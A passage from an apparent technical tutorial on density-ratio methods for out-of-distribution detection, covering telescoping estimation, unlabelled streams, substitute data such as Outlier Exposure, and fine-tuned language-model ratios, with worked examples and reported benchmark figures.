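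*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. In its experiments, the classifier method became unreliable when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. This gives 4.5 nats for the running example and 200 for $N(20,1)$.

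They also show that it can happen even with a simple model and perfect optimisation. In one test, both distributions are normal with mean 0, but one is a million times narrower than the other, and the classifier has a single unknown parameter. With 10,000 samples from each, the best-fitting value was far from the true one. This is expected, because the average number of wide samples that fall within five standard deviations of the narrow distribution's centre is only 0.04. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

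If future inputs come from the same two distributions, a simple classifier that separates the samples perfectly will make few errors, even if its ratios are wrong by many orders of magnitude. The wrong ratios matter for inputs that resemble neither sample. Suppose in-distribution inputs are centred on (0, 0) and OOD inputs on (20, 20), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate separates the samples perfectly, but at (20, 0), where the true ratio is 1, it can give $e^{200}$.

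A large network can also separate two finite samples whose distributions overlap. With 602,112 numbers per photograph, even a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand photographs, including a random one. A developer should therefore check the estimated ratios on held-out samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that classifiers trained with ordinary log loss are overconfident where training data are scarce. Its method instead has the network output an amount of evidence for each class, $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$, and computes the ratio as $(e_{\text{out}}+1)/(e_{\text{in}}+1)$, which is 1 when there is no evidence for either class.

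### Bridging the gap

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to place intermediate distributions between the two and multiply the ratios of neighbours:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}} = \frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_{\text{in}}}.$$

The intermediate densities cancel when the ratios along the chain are multiplied. Each sample from an intermediate distribution is a weighted combination of an OOD input and an in-distribution one, $\sqrt{1-a^2}\,x_{\text{out}} + a\,x_{\text{in}}$, with $a$ rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. A classifier trained on each pair of neighbouring distributions estimates their ratio.

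For $N(20,1)$ and $N(0,1)$, we can choose the weights so that the means are 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 0. Each adjacent pair is 2 nats apart, and the best classifier gets 16% of the inputs wrong, so there are enough errors to determine the slope. Each of the ten slopes is 2, and they add up to the correct 20.

In the test with the very narrow distribution, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also used ratios to model handwritten digits, with a known distribution in the denominator. When the denominator was a normal distribution, telescoping improved the fit from the single classifier's 1.99 bits per dimension to 1.35. When it was a flow that already modelled digits well, the two methods were almost equal, at 1.09 and 1.10. Telescoping therefore seems to help mainly when the gap between the two distributions is large.

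One weakness is that each classifier is trained on samples from its own part of the chain but applied to every new input. In the normal example, the log ratios are straight lines and extend correctly. This isn't guaranteed for images, although Rhodes and colleagues did not find it to be a problem in practice. The later paper *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate two-way classifiers with multinomial logistic regression, which distinguishes several distributions at once.

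With infinitely many steps, the product becomes an integral. If $p_t$ changes smoothly from $p_{\text{in}}$ at $t=0$ to $p_{\text{out}}$ at $t=1$, then

$$\log r(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

For the path $N(3t,1)$, the integrand is $3x - 9t$ and the integral is $3x - 4.5$, which is the correct log ratio. A network can learn the integrand from samples along the path, but earlier methods then had to run the network at many values of $t$ to compute the integral for each input.

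Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, reduce this to one run. They approximate the integrand by a sum $\sum_k h_k(x)\,g_k(t)$, where the $g_k$ are bump-shaped functions of $t$ with known integrals. The network outputs the coefficients $h_k(x)$, usually 400 of them, and the log ratio is their sum weighted by those integrals. In the example above, two terms would be enough: $3x$ times 1, and $-9$ times $t$, whose integral is ½.

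They tested the method on pairs of normal distributions up to 40 nats apart. At 40 nats, the mean squared error of the estimated divergence was between 0.5 and 2.3 for three types of bump and 456 for the fourth. The error was 3.3 for DRE-∞, an earlier method that ran its network 200 times. Using more bumps reduced the error in some cases and increased it in others, so the type and number of bumps need tuning on held-out data.

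Chen and colleagues also tested OOD detection, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and 300,000 varied small photographs in place of real OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.86 on near OOD sets and 0.92 on far ones. Another multi-step method, D³RE, had already reached 0.85 on the near sets, so the main gain was speed, with the evaluation taking 38 seconds instead of 285. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution, both methods reached only 0.61 on near OOD inputs.

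Chen and colleagues' baseline classifiers could probably have done much better with different training, even without bridging. In the same comparison, an ordinary classifier trained with log loss had an AUROC of just 0.53 on the near sets for CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.859 on CIFAR-100 and 0.982 on house numbers with an ordinary classifier and a similar collection of photographs, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022). They added the same random noise to both samples, which makes them overlap more, and included in-distribution images in the second sample.

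### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Labelling OOD inputs takes expert time, but a deployed model receives unlabelled inputs all day. Their density is the mixture $p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = 1-\pi+\pi\,r(x).$$

For any $\pi$ above zero, this rises with $r$. A classifier that learns to separate a clean in-distribution sample from the unlabelled stream therefore ranks inputs optimally without any labelled OOD inputs. For the same reason, mixing in-distribution images into the second sample doesn't change the ideal ranking.

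Here is the earlier example with three kinds of input, for a stream in which 20% of inputs are OOD:

| Kind | Share of in-distribution inputs | Share of the stream | Stream ratio | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 14% | 2.8 | 10 |
| B | 15% | 18% | 1.2 | 2 |
| C | 80% | 68% | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proposed this approach, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, developed the theory. Their main theorem doesn't need densities. A detector with false-alarm rate $F$ and miss rate $M$ accepts a share

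$$A = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi M$$

of the stream. At a fixed $F$, the detector that accepts the least of the stream also misses the fewest OOD inputs. A developer can measure $A$ and $F$ without any OOD labels, so the Neyman–Pearson problem becomes solvable from data.

The method works even where low density is the wrong signal, as with OOD inputs from $N(0,0.1^2)$. A single input near zero looks ordinary, but if 20% of the stream is OOD, about 13% of it falls within 0.063 of zero, compared with 5% of in-distribution inputs. A classifier can learn from this excess, which is detectable only across the whole sample.

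Kanamori and colleagues also apply density ratios to outlier detection. Their score is the inverse of the stream ratio, the density of the clean sample divided by that of the data under inspection, so it equals $1/(1-\pi+\pi r)$. Regular inputs score close to 1 and clear outliers score near 0. The true value can't exceed $1/(1-\pi)$, so when outliers are rare, a value far above 1 suggests an estimation error or a change in the regular inputs.

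### Why the base rate remains unknown

Ranking doesn't require $\pi$, but the cost formula does, and unlabelled data cannot determine it. Suppose we know exactly that $p_{\text{in}}$ is $N(0,1)$ and that $p$ is 80% $N(0,1)$ and 20% $N(3,1)$. We would see the same $p$ if 20% of inputs were OOD and followed $N(3,1)$, or if 40% were OOD and came from a source that produces $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ equally often, or even if every input were OOD and followed $p$ itself.

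Blanchard and colleagues resolve this by assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is not a mixture that includes $p_{\text{in}}$. The base rate is then the smallest share of OOD inputs consistent with the stream, and the lowest value of the stream ratio is $1-\pi$. In the table the lowest value is 0.85, which suggests a base rate of 15%. The true rate is 20%, and the estimate is too low because OOD inputs of kind C break the assumption.

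In general the method gives a lower limit. Since misses can only add to $A$, any detector satisfies

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{A}{1-F}.$$

If a detector with 5% false alarms rejects 30% of the stream, at least 26% of the inputs are OOD, apart from sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit on this fraction holds for all distributions when the inputs are continuous. Without further assumptions, one can therefore never be confident that a stream contains no OOD inputs, although one can become confident that it contains some. The upper limit described earlier, based on the median score, depends on the assumption that OOD inputs rarely have low scores.

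The estimate of $\pi$ affects the computed probability that an input is OOD, which is $1 - (1-\pi)/r$, where $r$ is the stream ratio. Without a good estimate, the developer can still use held-out in-distribution data to cap the false-alarm rate.

### How many OOD inputs the sample needs

When OOD inputs are rare, the stream looks almost the same as the clean sample. At a base rate of 1%, kind A makes up 5.45% of the stream, compared with 14% at a base rate of 20%. For its excess over 5% to be twice the standard error in a clean stream, we need about 9,400 unlabelled inputs at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one. The required number grows with $1/\pi^2$. Blanchard and colleagues' bound on the excess miss rate is proportional to $1/\pi$ and shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the sample needed to keep the bound fixed also grows roughly with $1/\pi^2$.

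They tested the method on 18 standard datasets, treating one class as in-distribution and the other as OOD. The table shows the AUROC on four of them. The second column is for a detector that uses only the in-distribution density, and the others are for the detector that also uses unlabelled data.

| Dataset | Density only | $\pi=0.5$ | $\pi=0.2$ | $\pi=0.1$ | $\pi=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
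| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| Heart (patients) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Mushrooms | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.566 |

Unlabelled data helped greatly on splice and ionosphere, where OOD inputs tend to lie in dense regions and the density detector does worse than chance. On heart, unlabelled data helped only at a base rate of 50%. The unlabelled heart sample had at most 50 patients, so at a base rate of 10% it contained no more than five OOD cases.

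Across all 18 datasets, the unlabelled-data method ranked clearly higher on average at 50% and clearly lower at 0%. At 10% and 20% it ranked somewhat lower, but not significantly. Scott and Blanchard's subtitle, "Unlabeled data definitely help", is true in the limit of large samples but too strong for samples of this size.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore also tried adding artificial, uniformly distributed points to the unlabelled sample. If the stream contains no OOD inputs, the classifier learns to separate in-distribution inputs from the artificial points, which amounts to rejecting low-density inputs. If the stream contains many OOD inputs, they outweigh the artificial points. With half as many artificial points as unlabelled inputs, this hybrid had the best average rank at base rates of 10% and 20%.

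Another response to rare OOD inputs is to use a less flexible model. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, argue that ordinary classifiers lose power here because a flexible model also fits chance differences between the samples. Their detector models the log ratio with a few Gaussian bumps, which compete during training to cover regions where the samples differ. The loss is equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler fit. To test whether a difference is real, they repeat the whole procedure on anomaly-free data and measure how often a difference as large arises by chance. A few bumps can represent compact clusters well, but probably not anomalies scattered thinly over many regions.

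### When the stream changes

The formula for the stream ratio assumes that the in-distribution part of the stream follows the same $p_{\text{in}}$ as the clean sample. If a clinic buys a new camera after collecting its clean sample, the classifier can separate the two samples by camera, and the detector will reject the new camera's images of ordinary patients. A clean sample from the same period and equipment as the stream avoids this, but someone has to check that it contains no out-of-distribution inputs.

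Future OOD inputs must also resemble those already in the stream, because a detector fitted to OOD inputs from $N(3,1)$ accepts almost every input from $N(-3,1)$. Refitting on recent inputs helps only after enough of the new kind have arrived, and until then the detector does not protect the model from them.

This second condition doesn't apply when the aim is to find OOD inputs in a batch that has already arrived, as when a clinic audits last year's cases. Blanchard and colleagues also tested this version and got better results, probably because the detector could learn from twice as many unlabelled inputs.

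## Replacing the missing samples with substitute data

A developer without OOD samples can use other data in their place. For a skin-disease classifier, such substitute data might be photographs of diseases left out of training, photographs of anything at all, or damaged copies of the training images. Let $p_{\text{sub}}$ be the density of the substitute data. A classifier that learns to separate them from the training data estimates

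$$r_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{sub}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad r(x) = r_{\text{sub}}(x)\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{sub}}(x)}.$$

Ranking inputs by $r_{\text{sub}}$ is optimal if $r$ rises with $r_{\text{sub}}$. This can happen even when $p_{\text{sub}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are quite different. Suppose in-distribution inputs are points in the plane that follow a standard normal distribution, and the real OOD inputs follow the same distribution moved 3 units to the right. The table shows how the best detector for each substitute performs on the real OOD inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%.

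| Substitute data | Miss rate on real OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| moved 3 units right | 8.8% |
| moved 1 unit right | 8.8% |
| moved 3 units diagonally, up and to the right | 32% |
| moved 3 units up | 95% |
| moved 3 units, each point in a random direction | 23% |

The distance doesn't matter in the first two rows, because both detectors rank points by their horizontal coordinate. The detector in the fourth row uses only the vertical coordinate, where the real OOD inputs are ordinary, so it does no better than rejecting points at random. The detector in the last row rejects everything more than 2.45 units from the centre and misses 23% of the real OOD inputs whichever direction they lie in, which is the main argument for a broad substitute.

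### Existing detectors as ratio tests

Zhang and Wischik show that many detectors already compare $p_{\text{in}}$ with a stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$, which they call an OOD proxy. The detectors' inventors often presented them as fixes for density-based detection.

| Detector | Stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|
| Reject low density | a constant |
| Correct for complexity | $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the compressed size of the image in bits |
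| Compare with a local model | a model of the training images that sees only small neighbourhoods of pixels |
| Compare with perturbed inputs | damaged copies of the training data |
| Train with outside data | a large collection of other images |
| Reject uncertain classifications | $e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities |

The last row implies the strangest OOD distribution. With ten classes, $e^{H}$ ranges from 1 for a certain classification to 10 for a completely undecided one, so the implied OOD inputs are ordinary in-distribution inputs, but with ambiguous ones up to ten times as common relative to clear ones. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what this distribution looks like.

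The same construction works for any score $s$, even a bad one. If $g$ is a positive, bounded and increasing function, then $s$ is an optimal score for detecting samples from a density proportional to $g(s(x))\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. A score is therefore not good just because it is equivalent to a ratio test. The framework is useful because it lets us ask whether the substitute density resembles any inputs the detector will receive. Zhang and Wischik leave open which substitutes work against many kinds of OOD input.

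### Perturbed copies of the training data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria absent from a classifier's training data. They trained an autoregressive model on sequences from ten known classes, but its likelihood separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's share of the letters G and C. Similarly, the likelihood of a clothing picture depended mostly on how many of its pixels were black.

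Their remedy treats an input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, which they assume to be independent. They train a second model on copies of the training data in which random positions, usually 10% to 20% of them, have a different letter or pixel value. The changes destroy distinctive patterns but leave the general composition roughly intact. If both models give the background the same density, it cancels:

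$$r_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{sub}}(x_B)\,p_{\text{sub}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{in}}(x_B)\,p_{\text{in}}(x_S)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{sub}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}.$$

The AUROC rose to 0.755 on bacteria. It rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against handwritten digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

The substitute data probably don't explain these gains. Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to separate original images from perturbed ones, and its AUROC for clothing against digits was 0.455. If both methods estimated $r_{\text{sub}}$ exactly, they would have the same AUROC. The result must therefore depend on how each network behaves on digits, which resemble neither the original nor the perturbed training images.

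Bitterwolf and colleagues later ran Ren and colleagues' code with the same settings and got an AUROC of 0.126 on house numbers instead of 0.931. Valdenegro-Toro still presents the method as much more effective than density alone, which seems too generous for photographs.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using real data instead, on the grounds that varied images and text are available in enormous quantities. Their method, Outlier Exposure, adds a second term to the model's usual loss. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general form, which is roughly

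$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sub}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x))\big].$$

For a classifier, the second term penalises unequal class probabilities on substitute images. The network thus learns to spread probability evenly across the classes for these images, and the detector rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low.

For a density model, the extra loss is $\max\{0,\,C - \log p_\theta(x_{\text{in}}) + \log p_\theta(x_{\text{sub}})\}$, where $C$ is the number of pixels. It is zero when the log likelihood of the in-distribution image is at least $C$ higher than that of the substitute image. A model trained this way no longer estimates $p_{\text{in}}$ alone, so its likelihood can also depend on the substitute data.

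### What each loss estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what several training methods would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let $u(x)$ be the probability that a training input at $x$ comes from the substitute data. Since $u(x)$ rises with $r_{\text{sub}}$, it is the optimal score when the real OOD inputs follow $p_{\text{sub}}$. Let $c_k(x)$ be the probability that an in-distribution input at $x$ belongs to class $k$, out of $K$ classes.

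The most direct method adds a background class to the classifier and labels all substitute inputs with it. The optimal output for the background class is $u(x)$, and the optimal output for an ordinary class is $(1-u)\,c_k$. A detector that uses the background output therefore recovers the posterior probability exactly. A detector that uses the highest ordinary output instead ranks inputs by $(1-u)\max_k c_k$, which also depends on the classifier's confidence.

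Energy-based detection looks different but recovers the same ranking as $u$. The energy is $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where the $f_k$ are the classifier's raw outputs. Training penalises energies above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$ on in-distribution inputs and energies below a higher limit $m_{\text{out}}$ on substitute inputs. Between the limits, the expected penalty at $x$ is proportional to

$$(1-u)(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + u\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2.$$

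Setting the derivative to zero gives $E = m_{\text{in}} + u\,(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})$, which rises with $u$. The penalty doesn't conflict with classification, because adding the same number to every $f_k$ changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

Outlier Exposure does not recover $u$. At each $x$, its loss compares the network's output with the correct class probabilities in a share $1-u$ of cases and with equal probabilities in the rest. The best output is the weighted average $(1-u)\,c_k + u/K$, and the highest class probability is

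$$(1-u)\Big(\max_k c_k - \frac1K\Big) + \frac1K.$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier trained with Outlier Exposure receives two inputs. The first is 10% likely to be a substitute image, but its class is unclear, with a highest $c_k$ of 0.3. The second is 60% likely to be a substitute image and has a highest $c_k$ of 0.9. The classifier's highest class probabilities are 0.28 for the first and 0.42 for the second, so the detector rejects the first before the second, although the density ratio gives the opposite order.

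Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins. The front of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct output for a photograph of it is a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ countries. Outlier Exposure gives the same output for a poker chip, so no threshold can separate the coin from the chip, even if the substitute data consist of poker chips. A classifier with a background class separates them easily, whether the detector uses the background output or the highest country output.

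### One substitute, several detectors

To compare the methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained detectors for CIFAR-10 with the same substitute data, about 8.9 million OpenImages photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Most detectors used the same network design and training schedule. They included a discriminator, a two-way classifier that separates CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. The team trained it both as a separate network and as one that shared all but its last layer with the CIFAR-10 classifier.

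The table gives miss rates, in percent, at a 5% false alarm rate. The average covers seven test sets that were not used in training: the four shown here, classrooms, and two kinds of artificial noise. The average excludes OpenImages, whose column covers held-out photographs.

| Detector | Average | House numbers | Faces | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.0 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
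| Separate discriminator | 23.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 0.00 |
| Jointly trained discriminator | 19.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 0.04 |
| Background output | 18.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 0.05 |
| Energy | 18.6 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 1.4 |
| Discriminator times confidence | 16.0 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 0.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 42.3 | 54.1 | 3.5 |

The substitute data help a great deal on average, but not on every test set. The jointly trained discriminator detects practically all images of classrooms, noise and faces. CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images account for 96% of its average miss rate, and on CIFAR-100 it does worse than a plain classifier trained without substitute data.

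The discriminator misses only 0.04% of OpenImages, so it must be close to the best possible test for the distribution it was built for. More training on OpenImages could hardly lower that rate, and there is little reason to expect it to improve the 77.5% figure. The error comes from the factor $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{sub}}$, which a developer cannot estimate without real OOD inputs.

The discriminator probably learned to recognise where the images came from as well as what they show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled selections from Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, and the discriminator does worst on the two test sets that share this origin. The plain classifier, by contrast, does worst on faces. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that a substitute should not differ from the training data in easily detected details.

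Outlier Exposure misses far fewer CIFAR-100 images than the discriminator does, but more OpenImages images. This fits the theory, since part of Outlier Exposure's score is the classifier's confidence, which depends less on the substitute data. The bias that makes it suboptimal against OpenImages seems to help it detect CIFAR-100 images.

Outlier Exposure doesn't always have a lower average miss rate than the discriminator. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution, the average is 31.9% for the discriminator and 35.0% for Outlier Exposure, even though the discriminator misses 95% of CIFAR-10 images, as many as random rejection would. Over five combinations of training and substitute data, the averages are 18.9% for the discriminator, 19.5% for Outlier Exposure and 18.4% for the product of the discriminator and the classifier's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider such differences minor and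 recommend the product as the safest choice when the OOD inputs are unknown.

### A language model and its fine-tuned copy

Developers who work with text may already have a suitable substitute. Many take a general language model, called the base model, and train it further on documents from their own field. The fine-tuned copy estimates $p_{\text{in}}$, and the base model can stand for text in general. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio

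$$r_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

The base model was probably trained on some text from the developer's field too. In theory this is harmless, because mixing in-distribution data into the substitute doesn't change the ideal ranking, as with an unlabelled stream.

With online forum posts as in-distribution and sentences from film reviews as OOD, the likelihood from the language model Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, because short texts have higher likelihoods than long ones. The ratio corrected this error and had an AUROC of 1.000. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant where the OOD inputs are much closer to the in-distribution ones, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.982 for a detector that also used the labels of the in-distribution requests.

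Spam is a good test of the substitute because only some spam is ordinary language. The table gives AUROCs for the smaller of the two Llama models tested. In the last column, a model fine-tuned on real spam replaces the base model.

| Spam collection | Likelihood alone | Base model as substitute | Model tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
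| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

Spammers misspell words in text messages to get past filters. These messages are improbable under both the fine-tuned model and a model of ordinary language, so the low likelihood that would help identify them cancels out in the ratio. The larger Llama model did even worse on text messages, scoring 0.810.

The ratio often fails for short questions, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model write an answer and compute the ratio for that too. A model tuned for mathematics responded to a question about nuclear power plants with pointless arithmetic, which makes the mismatch easier to detect. Although they conclude that the ratio for the answer alone consistently beats the alternatives, it never came first in their comparisons with the MATH dataset. For general reading-comprehension questions, its AUROC was 0.638, while the ratio for the answer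 given the question reached 0.739. But with a legal model and questions about everyday physical tasks, the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.992, and the answer given the question had 0.005. The answer alone is therefore the safer choice, but finding this out requires OOD questions.

Lin and Gu use Wikipedia as the substitute and work with a network's features instead of likelihoods. Their score is an input's distance to the nearest training texts minus half its distance to the nearest Wikipedia texts. This is only a rough estimate of the log ratio, which would use the logarithms of the distances. Subtracting the Wikipedia term raised the AUROC from 94.4% to 98.0% on Snips, a set of requests, and by about one percentage point or less on three other sets.

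More recent work builds on the comparison of two language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among current detection methods and also describes attempts to use the small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods produce. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the ratio method as the closest to its own setting, but replaces the fine-tuned copy with a lightweight model of how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer.

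*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) studies detectors of AI-written text, for which human writing is in-distribution. Some of these detectors flag any text that a language model finds very predictable. They estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ but don't divide by $p_{\text{in}}$, so they flag too much human writing. Using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human text as the denominator, with the best weight for it, raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 on one set and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another. The correction also made the detector less able to recognise text from different generators.

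### Pasted objects in road scenes

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes its substitute data by cutting objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasting them at random sizes and positions into street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. A small classifier then learns to distinguish pasted pixels from original ones using features from the encoder DINOv2, which stays fixed.

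The study compares ordinary log loss with the evidence-based ratio described earlier, which is 1 when there is no evidence for either class. The table shows the percentage of known pixels that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD pixels.

| Benchmark | Log loss | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Track (animals, unusual vehicles) | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Obstacle Track (small obstacles) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
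| Lost and Found (boxes, pallets) | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Road Anomaly | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The largest improvement is on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ substantially from the pasted COCO objects. This suggests that the evidence-based method helps most where the substitute data are a poor match for the real outliers.

A one-dimensional test in the same study helps explain why. In-distribution inputs follow $N(-0.4,1)$ and substitute inputs follow $N(0.4,1)$, so the true density ratio of substitute to in-distribution inputs is $e^{0.8x}$. At $x = 6$ this is about 120, and an ordinary classifier is confident that the input comes from the substitute. The study describes such confidence far from the training data as overconfidence. The confidence is correct for these two distributions, but it would be unjustified if the real OOD inputs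 came from a different distribution. The evidence-based method deliberately gives up some accuracy against the substitute to depend on it less.

The study describes its 2.5% as the lowest average among leading methods, but those methods do not all have results on the same benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with results for both the evidence-based ratio and a rival method called UNO, the study's figures average 2.8% for the ratio and 2.4% for UNO. UNO was trained on additional street scenes, and its pasted objects came from a collection with more kinds of object, so its lead may come from better data.

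### Choosing a substitute

For photographs of objects, Bitterwolf and colleagues agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that the substitute dataset should be large, varied and made up mainly of natural images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used only images of house numbers, the discriminator's score was not very informative by itself, and adding the classifier's confidence helped.

Variety is less useful when OOD inputs differ only subtly from in-distribution ones. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) finds that random natural images are not very informative for detecting manufacturing defects. A classifier can separate photographs of dogs and screws without using any detail of a screw's thread. Damaged or artificially altered screws would probably be a better substitute.

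Guha Roy and colleagues chose their substitute data in a similar way. They trained their dermatology detector on rare diseases that were neither among the 26 familiar conditions nor among the unseen ones in the test. They gave each rare disease its own output and added up those outputs to get the score, which worked much better than putting all the rare diseases in one class.

A substitute can rank inputs optimally and still give the wrong threshold. In the running example, a detector built with $N(1,1)$ as its substitute ranks inputs from $N(3,1)$ optimally, but its ratio is $e^{x-0.5}$ instead of the correct $e^{3x-4.5}$. If 1% of inputs are OOD and both errors are equally serious, the cost formula gives a threshold of 99. The detector then rejects inputs above 5.1 instead of 3.03 and misses 98% of OOD inputs instead of 51%. Setting the threshold with held-out in-distribution data is safer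 because it sets the false-alarm rate regardless of the substitute.

### Benchmarks that resemble the substitute

A detector can look better than it is if its test data resemble the substitute data it was trained on. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a developer who tested only on held-out OpenImages photographs would report a miss rate of 0.04%. Removing test images that duplicate training images doesn't solve this, because the detector had not seen the held-out photographs in training. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images work better than perturbed ones as substitutes partly because they more closely resemble the benchmarks' OOD sets.

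Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a test with three datasets. The first is in-distribution, the second stands in for the missing OOD samples when building the detector and setting its threshold, and the third supplies the OOD inputs for the test. They repeat this for every available combination and average the accuracy. A two-way classifier that separates the first two datasets well can fail on the third. Across more than 10,000 experiments, the accuracy of existing methods fell toward that of random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic.

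Shafaei and colleagues assume that learning a reliable "none of these" class is not viable in practice, because its variety is hard to capture in a finite sample and would require a much more complex model. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic for inputs far from the training data, since a large substitute dataset nearly eliminated misses on faces and classrooms. Their results on CIFAR-100 support the assumption for inputs close to the training data.

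The third dataset also has to be a different kind of data from the substitute. If both consist of web photographs, success on one predicts success on the other but is little evidence of how the detector will handle images from a broken camera. Ren and colleagues' bacteria benchmark partly avoids this problem by splitting the data by date. The known classes are bacteria discovered before 2011, the tuning classes were discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test classes were discovered later. This tests a detector on bacteria that nobody could have included when building it. Detection was generally better for new bacteria that were genetically further from the known ones, so the benchmark's average still depends on which species biologists happened to discover after 2016.

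## When the detector protects a classifier

The dermatology detector is meant to prevent wrong diagnoses, and in-distribution photographs can also lead to them. Suppose a photograph looks equally like two familiar conditions. The classifier will be wrong about half the time on such photographs, so asking a clinician would probably be better. A detector that ranks inputs by the density ratio $r(x)$ accepts the photograph anyway, because it is an ordinary in-distribution input.

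### A rule for both kinds of bad prediction

The conditional risk $R(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss on an in-distribution input at $x$. If a wrong label costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing, it is the probability that the label is wrong. Let $c_{\text{rej}}$ be the cost of rejecting an in-distribution input. As before, a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and rejecting an OOD input costs nothing. Weighting each cost by how common the two kinds of input are at $x$, accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

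$$(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,R(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,c_{\text{miss}} \le (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c_{\text{rej}}.$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

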